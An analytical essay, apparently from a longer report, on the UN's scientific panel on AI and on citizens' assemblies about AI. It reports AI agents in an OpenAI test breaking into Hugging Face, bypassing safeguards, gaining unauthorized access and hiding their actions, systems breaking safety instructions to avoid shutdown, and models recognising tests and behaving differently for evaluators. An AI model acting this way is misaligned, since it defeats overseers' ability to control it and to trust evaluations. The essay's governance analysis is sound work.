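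The panel has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, and no nationality may have more than two seats. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out that over half of the members are based in Europe and North America, including nine in the United States. The panel therefore probably has less daily experience of AI in poorer countries than its list of nationalities suggests, although a West African researcher at an American university may know both places well. It has no seats for laypeople, because candidates needed outstanding expertise in AI or a related field. The member closest to being an outsider is Bengio's co-chair, Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

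### How independent is it of governments?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) lets governments approve the summary of each report line by line. Governments disagreed about whether to give themselves any such role in the UN's AI panel. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to have a loose guiding role and more say over nominations. Richer countries strongly opposed anything that might let governments influence the science.

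The richer countries largely got their way. The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, and members have promised not to take instructions from any government. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden complained that it was unclear whether states could filter what the panel publishes. The panel's documents are fairly reassuring on this point, and the panel states in its report that it had full discretion over the content.

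At the IPCC, a meeting of all member governments decides how to prepare reports and handle conflicts of interest. Oweke says negotiators could not agree on such principles for the AI panel and settled for a vague resolution. The panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs therefore have to both write the rules and apply them. This protects the panel from ministers, but nobody outside the panel has a clear duty to check that the rules are good.

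The panel's support staff are also disputed. Oweke reports that governments did not want to entrust the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, but that office now coordinates it. The Umeå researchers want a firewall between the science and this office, which has its own policies to promote. A partial firewall exists, since three drafting and editing staff answer to the panel on content and to the United Nations University on administration. But the nine rapporteurs work for other parts of the UN, including two from the ITU, which convened the commission of technology executives. None of this shows that anyone slanted the report, but critics will notice such an arrangement.

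### Interests and donors

The panel's independence from industry is harder to judge. Oweke counts four members who work mainly for big American technology companies. Industry also funds much AI research, so professors may depend on it too. Barring everyone with industry ties would exclude many of the people who know most about frontier systems, so disclosure becomes more important.

The panel's *FAQ* states that members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, but it mentions no duty to publish the disclosures. The preliminary report names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, which the Umeå researchers describe as rooted in technology-sector wealth. The report does not give the amounts or any conditions. Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence of capture, but they object that the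 public has to take the panel's independence on trust.

Three other bodies handle experts' interests in different ways. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual disclosures confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) also covers authors, review editors and the professional staff of its technical support units. Confidential disclosure is therefore not unusual, and a good committee can make it work. The UN's AI panel has not shown the public that it has such a committee, or how one would decide when a member should step aside.

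On 25 September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), a Byline Times investigation, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies the panel had assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The panel's general position is that its disclosure rules and having members serve in a personal capacity help keep its advice impartial.

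An acknowledged conflict of interest does not show that a donor changed a finding. Four days before the investigation appeared, the panel had publicly criticised the security practices behind a serious incident at OpenAI, which a captured body would be unlikely to do. But people outside the panel cannot tell how it dealt with the conflicts. Publishing the interests at the start would have been embarrassing for a day or two, whereas once a newspaper has found them, even innocent ties look deliberately hidden.

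### What does "broad consensus" mean?

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. That was too little time for forty people from different disciplines to settle every disagreement about AI. The report's disclaimer calls it a broad consensus, says that "no member is expected to endorse every single point", and describes members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral" (presumably meaning "unanimous").

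Tucker and colleagues misquote the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point", a much stronger statement that would mean all 40 members objected to something. Their underlying complaint still holds. The panel's job includes recording scientific disagreement, but a reader of the disclaimer cannot tell whether two members or 20 had doubts, or which findings they doubted.

They also ask why the report gives so much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk and less to the harms and inequalities that existing systems already cause. These priorities match the research interests of some prominent members. The critics do not doubt those members' integrity, but without an account of how the panel chose its topics, nobody can tell whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or the membership. They make five proposals:

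- The panel should publish its method for weighing evidence, choosing priorities and deciding what counts as consensus.
- It should publish meeting summaries, the evidence people submit and its responses to expert comments.
- Where members disagree, it should set out the competing views and how strong the evidence is for each.
- Members' interests and donors' payments and conditions should be public, and a standing committee should have rules for excluding members with conflicts.
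- Donors should pay into a common fund, so that no country's money is attached to a particular product, and the scientific work should be separate from the secretariat.

The critics do not oppose the idea of a panel. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the earlier UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, as the article discloses.

A drawback of the second proposal is that a member whose government dislikes criticism may speak less freely if records of the discussion become public. The third would take little to implement and seems the most useful, although it might reduce the panel's influence at first, since survey respondents tend to prefer panels that largely agree. But hidden disagreement can do more harm if it comes out later.

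The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed noting dissenting opinions in the report and having an advisory council approve it, by a two-thirds majority if the council could not reach consensus. The same majority could have changed the report's wording, which the Oxford group thought would encourage political support. Noting dissent would have made disagreements visible, but letting the council change the wording might have brought back the political editing that the UN panel was designed to avoid.

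### The Hugging Face brief

The panel's first brief, published on 21 September 2026, shows how hard it is to keep values out of a technical report. Earlier that year, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. They bypassed the test's safeguards and gained unauthorized internet and administrator access.

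The panel drew two lessons in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The "more insidious and grave concern" was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing.

Three of the Umeå researchers, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), thought the panel had its priorities in the wrong order. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* argues that the system did what its makers had built it to do. If a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces few rules, harmful shortcuts are the logical result. The researchers object to the brief's description of agents as "cheating" or making a "sacrifice" for the group, because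 they think it shifts blame from the company to the software. They would rather rely on legal liability, which already exists and does not depend on contested predictions of catastrophe.

This criticism is partly fair. The brief discusses liability but mentions difficulties such as proving causation and deciding what counts as reasonable care, and by the critics' account it spends most of its length on technical control. The panel also chose this incident over many others. But bad security and bad training can both be to blame, since bad training can make agents try to leave and bad security can let them succeed. The break-in also happened whatever verbs people use to describe it, and the critics are too confident when they say that agents' written reasoning shows only what output is plausible. Researchers disagree about how far such reasoning reflects what a system is doing.

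The order in which a report lists causes suggests who should act. Readers will look to engineers if training comes first, and to judges and insurers if the company's conduct does. The panel is not allowed to recommend policy, but it cannot avoid steering readers in this way. Salvaggio (2026) makes a similar point in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* about the panel's definition of AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", whereas the OECD's 2019 definition mentioned objectives set by humans. A definition is weak evidence of bias, and Salvaggio acknowledges that the preliminary report elsewhere blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions.

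McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, goes further and argues that the panel's mandate cannot be "strictly scientific", because deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk is political. This is another example of Pamuk's paradox, and the practical remedy is for the panel to admit these political choices and explain them.

The panel has been more careful about uncertainty than British ministers were about BSE. According to its release, the brief neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. On the day it came out, Bengio distinguished what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive,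 said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". The release also said that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". dpa-AFX reported that line but left out the caveat about prediction. Southwood's warning about BSE was omitted in the same way, although it would have made people more worried, whereas the panel's caveat would have made them less worried.

### The case for the panel

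Most governments cannot examine frontier AI for themselves. The preliminary report says even many advanced economies lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Without the panel, a minister in a small country would have to rely on the companies, a larger country's government or the news. When the Assembly appointed the members, Guterres said the panel would let all states "engage on an equal footing", regardless of their technological capacity (Euronews, 2026). That is optimistic, because reading the same report gives countries a common starting point but not the same computers or bargaining power.

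The panel may also ask questions that industry has little reason to fund. Oweke argues that commercial funding has skewed AI research towards applications and away from effects on society, and that the panel is the first global institution set up to address this gap. In his view, no existing body could replace it if it fails, because none has the same combination of scope, representation and standing.

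The panel's critics mostly want it to work better. The UK, which voted for the panel, said trust in its independence and rigour was essential to its legitimacy. The panel was only three months old when it wrote its first report, while the IPCC takes six or seven years over each assessment. It would be unreasonable to expect a complete set of procedures that early, but more reasonable to expect one by the next annual report, which will inform a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

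### Why is AI harder to advise on?

The British ministry could have measured caesium on the Cumbrian fells before 1986 if it had thought to. An AI panel often cannot collect the equivalent evidence, because companies own the systems and test results. The preliminary report warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments themselves. The Umeå researchers point out that the panel then relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them, including benchmark scores. The panel has few alternatives, but it could give the source of each important figure and say how far it had discounted that figure.

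Access would help more than labelling. PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) observes that neither the United States nor China shows much interest in opening its AI laboratories to an international body. The article finds some hope in nuclear history. Inspections looked politically impossible in 1953, but by 1957 Washington and Moscow had decided that seeing into each other's programmes was better than secrecy, and the International Atomic Energy Agency was in operation. The comparison is limited because private companies, as well as governments, hold today's secrets. The panel's mandate also excludes military AI, which many people would consider one of the most important parts of the subject and where secrecy is likely to be greatest.

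Publishing test results may not be enough, even if companies agree to it. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and according to the preliminary report, leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. If a system behaves well because it recognises the test, the results will accurately record its behaviour in the test but mislead readers about how it behaves elsewhere. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of overseeing AI, from criminal sentencing software to voluntary commitments by frontier laboratories. The main obstacle to checking the sentencing software is trade secrecy, and any competent statistician could check it after disclosure, but disclosure is not enough for frontier models that adjust their behaviour to their evaluators.

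Rost also found that legitimacy was under strain more consistently than the ability to correct or shut down a system. One person made all the ratings, and Rost acknowledges that the weakest institutions also tend to oversee the most capable systems, so the study cannot separate the effects of weak institutions from those of more capable systems. The problem of models recognising tests does not depend on those ratings. An advisory panel needs permission to read the old tests and independent people who can design new ones.

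The other difficulty is that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act on it, which the preliminary report calls an "evidence dilemma". The report cites a study in which the length of the software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become about three to eight times longer between annual reports. The United Nations University (2025) had already concluded that AI needs faster reporting than traditional scientific panels provide.

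The panel publishes short briefs to address this, and the Hugging Face brief came out about two months after the incident. But Oweke notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the panel released this one as an "advance unedited version". The third Umeå proposal is therefore more important when the panel works quickly, because a panel that has had less time to check its work should be more open about which parts its members doubt.

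### Decisions outside the panels

Governments are already acting on frontier AI models before the advisory panels have matured, and they can do so quickly without a public report from any advisory body. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce used an export-control directive to make Anthropic disable two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide for 18 days. Tucker and colleagues criticise officials for imposing and then reversing the suspension at their own discretion, without a process set out in law. They fear that the UN panel will encourage more such interventions by describing existing rules as unfit for frontier models. The panel's report came out after this intervention, so it cannot have prompted it, and there is no evidence that better advice would have prevented it.

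Other governments want a permanent institution. dpa-AFX reported that on the day the panel published its brief, 22 countries declared that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control" and indicated that an independent supervisory body was needed. Guterres noted a call to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Such a body would need access to laboratories, which the panel lacks. Its supporters would also have to persuade the American government, which objected to the panel even though the panel can only write reports.

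Critics of these AI panels have fewer ways to challenge them in court than the medical groups had with Kennedy's vaccine advisers, because the Federal Advisory Committee Act does not cover UN panels or a company's own council. A liability case of the kind the Umeå researchers favour would instead concern a company's conduct. The court could order the company to produce internal records that the UN panel can only request. But it would decide only whether the company was liable for a particular harm, not how much risk from AI agents the public should have to accept.

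## What has public deliberation on AI produced so far?

Since 2023, governments, universities and AI companies have asked ordinary people what should happen with AI. Their recommendations have been sensible, and mostly about jobs, education and honest labelling. No government promised in advance to carry them out. Organisers have generally not asked how fast companies should develop frontier AI or how much risk from it the public would accept.

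### Belgium's 60 citizens

Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU in the first half of 2024, and its foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, used the occasion to run a citizens' panel on AI. The ministry said it chose the theme because AI had become "an extremely hot topic".

The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU (2024) describes, in its report *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, an effort to recruit people who usually decline to take part. The ministry's contractors sent 16,200 letters to random addresses, half of them to people in less favourable social and economic circumstances, and 1,170 people volunteered. Members received €320 and free childcare. The final 60 were still slightly more educated than intended, as 47 per cent had been to university or another higher college, against a target of 41 per cent. Only three people dropped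 out over the three weekends.

The organisers asked the panel how it saw AI developing in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brought, and what European politicians and companies should focus on over the next five years. They wanted a broad vision more than specific recommendations, because technical details could soon be out of date. On the first day, the members watched demonstrations of 15 AI applications. They then chose their own themes and questioned experts about them.

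In April the members approved nine messages almost unanimously. They wanted AI to help workers without replacing them. They also wanted people to be involved throughout important decisions, such as a medical diagnosis or a loan, not just to sign off at the end. Their bolder ideas included taxing robots to pay for retraining and giving the EU the power to force companies to withdraw AI systems that broke its rules.

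The panel also thought governments needed experts who knew as much as the industry did, and that these advisers should be neutral, independent and public. It said elected officials should make the final decisions and be open about how they had used the advice. But the members advised against expert committees, which they thought would be too slow for AI.

The citizens presented their report on 25 May 2024. In the Belgian FPS Foreign Affairs' *Citizen's panel on AI issues*, the prime minister thanks them and says their work can feed into EU policies, and a vice-president of the European Commission says it can inspire all levels of government. Neither official accepts or rejects any particular message. The members had asked for more, writing that they had done their share and now expected decision-makers to do theirs. They were also surprised that the Belgian media had taken so little interest.

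The timing made a stronger response unlikely. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, two months before the panel first met. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU acknowledged in its press release that there was still some distance between the citizens' concerns and the Act, but by then the panel could no longer change it. The organisers hoped instead to influence the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029, a much vaguer document that leaders adopted a month after the presentation.

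### Citizenwashing?

Petit and Oleart, who observed the Belgian panel at work, think it was mainly for show. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026), they use "citizenwashing" for exercises that create the illusion of acting for a representative group of citizens without seriously considering what those citizens say. They argue that the Belgian panel and an earlier EU panel on virtual worlds built support for policies that large technology companies had already shaped.

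Petit and Oleart argue that the questions assumed AI would continue to develop, which left the panel no obvious way to object to that development. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from research, consulting and business. Petit and Oleart saw no trade unions or digital rights groups among them, although such groups were then criticising the AI Act for protecting human rights too weakly. They also describe a moderator cutting off a member who asked why a session on defence had discussed AI in Ukraine but not in Gaza.

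The organisers would answer that the citizens set the direction. They deliberately gave no opening lecture on what AI is, because it would have imposed a framework on the discussion. Petit and Oleart reply that the demonstrations imposed one instead, along with a reading list that included a book by the president of Microsoft. They are probably right, because somebody has to decide what a panel sees first, and 15 working products make a different impression from, say, an hour with people who have lost their jobs.

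Their most serious charge is that the organisers worried about how critical the members were in the early sessions and changed the choice of speakers for the last weekend to "re-balance" this. It affects how to read the panel's own survey, which the members filled in at the start and the end:

| Statement or question (scored out of 5) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust artificial intelligence | 2.6 | 3.8 |
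| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Trust in the Belgian federal government | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Trust in the European institutions | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Citizens chosen by lot can develop a vision on complex issues | 3.8 | 4.4 |

The members may have become less worried because they learned more, or because the organisers invited more reassuring speakers. Without a comparison group, nobody can separate these two effects. After three weekends hosted by their government, the members trusted AI and citizens' panels much more, but their trust in the government barely rose. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that such panels will restore trust in institutions.

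Petit and Oleart are less convincing when they write that calls for private investment, low taxes and public-private partnerships dominated the panel's economic ideas. The panel did want more investment, but it also called monopolies in AI a danger to democracy, suggested the robot tax and asked whether the present economic model was still viable. Even if the panel was designed to please large technology companies, not all of its conclusions would have done so.

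### An assembly at a technical university

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends discussing AI at EPFL, a federal technical university in Lausanne. EPFL's AI Center organised the assembly with the University of Geneva and shared the cost with a foundation.

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives unusually full figures on who took part. The organisers sent a questionnaire to 7,000 random addresses and got 734 replies. Of these, 177 were from people willing and able to attend all four days, and the organisers picked the 40 members by weighted lottery.

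| Share of each group | Answered the questionnaire | Volunteered | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| University graduates | 44% | 49% | 37.5% |
| On the political right (8 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 10) | 11% | 7% | 8% |

The lottery overcorrected for the surplus of graduates among the volunteers and only partly corrected the shortage of people on the political right. It could not correct for the nine in ten people who never answered the questionnaire. The organisers thought the technical subject had put some of them off.

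The members chose five issues themselves and approved 20 proposals by the organisers' count, although the English version lists 19. They wanted a new federal office for AI, an independent body to audit whether AI users and providers behave ethically, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also proposed a label certifying that a human made something, and more money for sports clubs, scouts and theatre so that people would keep meeting in person.

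In one proposal, members asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. EPFL had hosted the assembly, and a professor from its AI Center gave the opening lecture. There is no sign that the organisers pushed for this proposal. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and universities were already the most trusted organisations in the questionnaire. Of the respondents, 57 per cent trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 per cent for technology companies. But a finance minister could still reasonably discount a funding request made at an institution that might receive the money. The organisers could have avoided this problem by holding the assembly elsewhere and choosing a different lecturer.

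Two members of the national parliament spoke to the assembly, but no public authority had agreed to respond to its proposals. The organisers presented the results as a basis for further discussion and said they would look for ways to bring them into future debates.

### Ireland's health jury

In 2024, a citizens' jury of 24 people in Ireland considered AI in health care. A health service runs hospitals and buys software, so it can act on such advice much more directly than the EU can act on a vision of AI in society. But a jury on health care has no reason to discuss anything else AI might do.

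An Irish parliamentary committee has repeatedly called for a national citizens' assembly on AI. Convening one takes a resolution of both houses of parliament, so in practice the committee needs the government's support. The resolutions that set up recent Irish assemblies have also committed the government to respond in parliament to each recommendation, which the Belgian and Swiss members would have valued.

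### California asks about jobs

In May 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom opened Engaged California, the state's public deliberation programme, to all residents for the first time, with AI as the subject. Officials had previously tried the programme with survivors of the Los Angeles fires and with state employees (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026)).

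The questionnaire covered how AI had affected people's jobs, how they expected it to affect the economy and what the government should do about it, Government Technology reported. It closed on 2 July, and smaller groups then began discussing the subject, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026).

Two weeks after the launch, Newsom issued an executive order on AI and the workforce. Under the order, state departments must incorporate the programme's findings "to the extent practicable" (quoted in Cosio Moreno and Krumrei, 2026, *California wants to hear from you*). The Belgian and Swiss organisers could offer nothing this firm. The order still leaves each department to decide what is practicable and doesn't require it to explain why it ignored a finding.

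Newsom announced the results on 13 October. Three themes had the most support: making AI companies answer for the harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. None of these is specifically about jobs. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), a news story based on the governor's announcement, gives no figures for how many people took part or how many backed each theme. Anyone could answer the questionnaire, so respondents may have had stronger opinions than other Californians, as with GM Nation? in Britain.

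Five weeks later the state published a second set of recommendations, this time on the most dangerous kinds of AI. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises them. Under these recommendations, the state would set safety standards for AI companies, require independent testing, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. A state agency wrote the report after consulting California's emergency services office and four experts (three professors and a former White House digital officer).

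The same agency was helping to develop Engaged California. The state therefore had a working system for asking residents about AI, but used it to ask about jobs while a small group of experts advised on catastrophic risk. There is a case for leaving catastrophic risk to experts, because the state was responding to dozens of recent incidents and most people know little about how to shut down a model safely. But deciding how tightly to cap self-improving AI also means deciding how much risk to accept in return for faster progress, and Weinberg thought experts had no special authority on that kind of question. The answer would matter more in California than almost anywhere else, because 33 of the 50 leading privately held AI companies are there.

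The recommendations fit the public's wish for accountability and safety rules, so Californians would quite likely approve of them. But officials cannot tell from this general wish whether people want a cap on self-improving AI or how strict it should be.

A bill in the California Legislature, AB 2103, would improve the programme by keeping outside funders from helping to choose topics and by requiring the state to report each year on what had happened to the results of earlier deliberations.

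### Letters to the government

Most governments that want the public's opinion on AI simply invite written comments. Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three such consultations in *Lost in Translation: Policymakers are not really listening to Citizen Concerns about AI*.

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | AI models that anyone can download and run | A national plan for adopting AI |
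| Open for comment | June to August 2023 | February to March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Responses | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals (36% of published responses) | Individuals (74%) | Academics (57.5%) |
| What the government did next | Published a response and set up a temporary expert group | Sent a report to the White House | Published the final plan six days later |

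Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments really changed its policy because of the comments. The evidence for this is strong in Colombia's case. The ministry told them that its staff had carefully analysed the comments and used them to refine the plan, but the final version kept the structure and content of the draft, and six days was little time to rethink a national plan. At least one respondent had trouble finding the draft. The American officials asked nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, which would have discouraged nearly anyone without a professional interest. They did not show in their report how the answers had affected it.

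The verdict seems harsh on Australia. Its government also held a virtual town hall and a series of round tables, then published a document linking what people had said to what it planned to do. Several respondents wanted specialist oversight of AI, and the temporary expert group, which worked until September 2024, was a response to them. The consultation therefore led to a modest change, although its main result was another committee of experts.

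Aaronson and Moreno also criticise all three governments because less than 1 per cent of the population responded. This standard is unrealistic, since it would require more than three million responses in the United States. The Belgian panel had only 60 members in a country of nearly 12 million, but it was much more representative than any of these consultations because the organisers sought out people who would not have written in.

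### When AI companies ask the public

AI companies ran their own experiments with public input in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting rules. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to help set rules for AI. Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave.

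Some of this work had practical effects. In 2024, Anthropic added one principle from its exercise, on respecting the rights of disabled people, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. OpenAI announced a team to build on what its grant-holders had learned, and in 2025 it changed parts of its written rules for models after surveying about 1,000 people. Companies can act on public input faster than governments because they can rewrite a chatbot's instructions within hours. The French government needed a year and a new law to respond to its climate convention.

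But the companies chose the questions, asking how their products should behave but not whether to train a more powerful model or how long to test it first. They also decided which answers to use, and nobody outside the companies could make them follow through.

### Shared ground and missing questions

The Belgian and Swiss panels met a year and a half apart and reached similar conclusions. Both wanted clear labels to distinguish human work from AI's, better protection for artists and authors, and much more public education. They also thought companies that profit from replacing workers should help pay for the consequences, and insisted that people must stay in charge of important decisions. The Belgians shared the Californians' concern about AI's effect on the environment. Because the groups had different organisers, this agreement is some evidence that the conclusions did not depend entirely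 on who ran the meetings. Few of the ideas would have been new to a minister, so the panels are more useful as a guide to people's priorities than as a source of policies.

Neither panel wanted AI development to stop. The Belgians wanted Europe to invest more and decide faster, and they worried that international controls might slow Europe down while other powers carried on. They still called for global agreements on social justice, AI's climate impact, and ethics, including the use of AI in war. They pointed to existing agreements on nuclear weapons and landmines, and thought willing countries should start without waiting for the rest. This call for agreements was the closest either panel came to addressing the control of frontier AI.

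The organisers' questions do not fully explain this gap. In the Swiss questionnaire, 63 per cent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, a larger share than had the same level of concern about job losses. The Swiss members were free to choose their own issues. They wrote in their preamble that AI was perhaps developing too fast for politics to keep up, and that they wanted limits on its power to make decisions on its own. Yet none of their proposals deals directly with losing control of AI.

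One possible reason is that the members were mostly writing to Swiss authorities, who can fund a research centre or create a label but cannot tell an American laboratory what to build. The lectures may also have influenced them, since the opening one covered how AI works, what resources it uses and what Switzerland was doing about AI. They also met in November 2025, before the break-ins and escapes of 2026 made loss of control a regular news story. A panel with the same freedom might choose differently now, but organisers who want an answer about the pace of frontier AI would be safer asking about it directly, as the planners of a proposed global citizens' assembly intend to.

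## How could lay judgement be built into advice on frontier AI?

The UN's AI panel has no seats for laypeople, and the citizens who discussed AI in Belgium, Switzerland and California did not report to an expert panel. A government that wanted to combine expert and lay advice could choose from several designs. Most come from other fields, and none has a track record on frontier AI.

The simplest way is to give laypeople seats on the expert panel. A panel of 15 might reserve five seats for them and, like Britain's fertility regulator, bar anyone with a stake in the industry from the chair. Lay members could pass a security check and read confidential test results, which would be hard to arrange for an assembly of 100. They could also challenge a remit that leaves out what people care about, for example by asking why the panel was studying cyberattacks and ignoring jobs. They would do less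 to stop the panel from presenting value choices as findings, because they would sign the same agreed report as everyone else.

*Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise* (Levie, 2024) reports that Pamuk, who described the paradox of scientific advice, would let committee members publish minority opinions, as judges on the US Supreme Court do. *Judging the Science*, Alexander Stern's review of her book in Issues in Science and Technology, gives an early precedent. In 1801 the French government asked a committee of engineers to choose between two plans for a canal tunnel, and they returned conflicting majority and minority opinions. Napoleon was enraged, but the opinions showed him how divided the engineers were.

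Another design has experts and laypeople work separately. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society will bear and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted properly, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident. In an emergency, officials would act quickly within limits that an assembly had helped set beforehand.

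The expert panel could mark every conclusion in its draft that depends on a value judgement, such as how sure it must be before it calls a model dangerous. A lay panel would make those judgements, and the experts would use them to finish the report. This deals directly with value choices presented as findings. But the experts may not notice all their own value judgements, so the lay panel should see the whole draft and be able to decide any that the experts had not marked. The lay panel would still have to trust most of the experts' estimates, including any that were overconfident or that suited an employer.

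### A hearing before a citizen jury

Pamuk's main proposal would test those estimates in public. It adapts the "science court" that the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed in the 1960s, in which scientists would defend rival positions and cross-examine each other before scientist judges, who would settle only the facts. President Ford and 28 scientific organisations supported the idea, according to *Zeynep Pamuk's "Politics and Expertise"* (Pamuk, 2022). In 1976 Minnesota tried to use such a court in a dispute about a power line across farmland. Levie reports that the farmers rejected it as a ploy to give power to unelected experts.

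Pamuk keeps the cross-examination but replaces the judges with a randomly selected citizen jury, which considers facts and values together. As Stern describes it, members of the public start a case with a petition, then argue one side, with some public money to recruit scientists. The court's own staff recruit scientists to argue the other side. The jury's verdict goes to politicians or officials as advice. Pamuk told Levie that she hesitated to give a randomly selected body more than advisory power, because doing so would disempower everyone else.

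Of all the designs, the science court should be the best at exposing false certainty, because each side has a motive to find weak points in the other's evidence. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), Pamuk concedes that people who watch scientists disagree may stop listening to them, but she thinks overstating a consensus that later proves wrong does more damage. An open dispute also shows people how far scientists disagree. They can see, for example, that no scientist on either side is calling vaccines hugely dangerous. This is less reassuring for AI, because serious researchers disagree about whether it could cause a catastrophe at all.

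The format has other drawbacks. As Pamuk describes it to Undark, the jury chooses between two positions, which could exclude a compromise such as releasing a model to a few users first. For the hearing to work, the court would also need the power to make a company hand over its test results. Vested interests could still influence the hearing, since a rival company could pay for the petitioners' case.

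Evidence on how jurors would react is limited. According to Gavi's *Could 'Science Courts' help build public trust?*, students in a University of Minnesota course have argued cases before juries of local volunteers since 2018. One juror said he trusted the information because he saw the students as impartial. Experts whom a petitioner had recruited to win would not have that advantage.

### A standing citizens' council

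In East Belgium, Belgium's small German-speaking region, citizens decide when to call a lay panel and what to ask it. The regional parliament voted in 2019 to create a permanent Citizens' Council of 24 people, whom officials now choose by lot from former panel members. The council picks topics and calls a separate citizens' panel for each. Chwalisz (2019) reports that, under the original rules, a third of the council's seats changed hands every six months, and each panel had up to 50 members and met at least three times over three months.

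Parliament does not have to accept a panel's recommendations, but Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) notes that parliament must debate them twice within a year. Bürgerrat's *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact* reports that parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four panels, in full or modified form, and gave detailed reasons when it refused. Of the 14 recommendations on care, seven had an effect. As with the French climate convention, these figures do not show what parliament would have done without the panels.

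For AI, the council's most useful feature would be its control of the agenda. The organisers of AI assemblies have mostly avoided asking how much risk from frontier systems people would accept, and a standing council could insist on addressing that question. The compulsory debates would make its answer hard to ignore. But a council would not make the experts it hears from more candid about their uncertainty, or reveal who funds them.

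It might also struggle to keep up. East Belgium first planned one to three panels a year but cut this to about one because the staff and council could not follow up several sets of recommendations at once, according to Deliberative Democracy Digest's *The Ostbelgien Model*. The region has its own legislative powers but fewer than 80,000 inhabitants, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Ostbelgien Model*. Luxembourg's parliament, the Chamber of Deputies, has studied whether a whole country could have something similar. Its *Can Citizen Participation Be Institutionalised?* (2025) compares eight such arrangements, several of them regional and some still experimental.

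*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes an American version with more power. A council of 100 randomly selected citizens would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing. It would choose three "constitutions", the documents that set out the values a company trains its AI models to follow. The candidates would be drafts by AI companies and research groups, plus any public submission with 100,000 signatures. Companies that wanted federal contracts for their models would have to adopt one of the three chosen constitutions.

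This would put some value choices in public hands without forcing any company to take part. But a constitution governs how a model behaves, so the council would have no say on whether the model is safe to release. Experts from government and industry would also write the briefing, which gives the companies a good chance to influence the council before it starts.

### Working through a release decision

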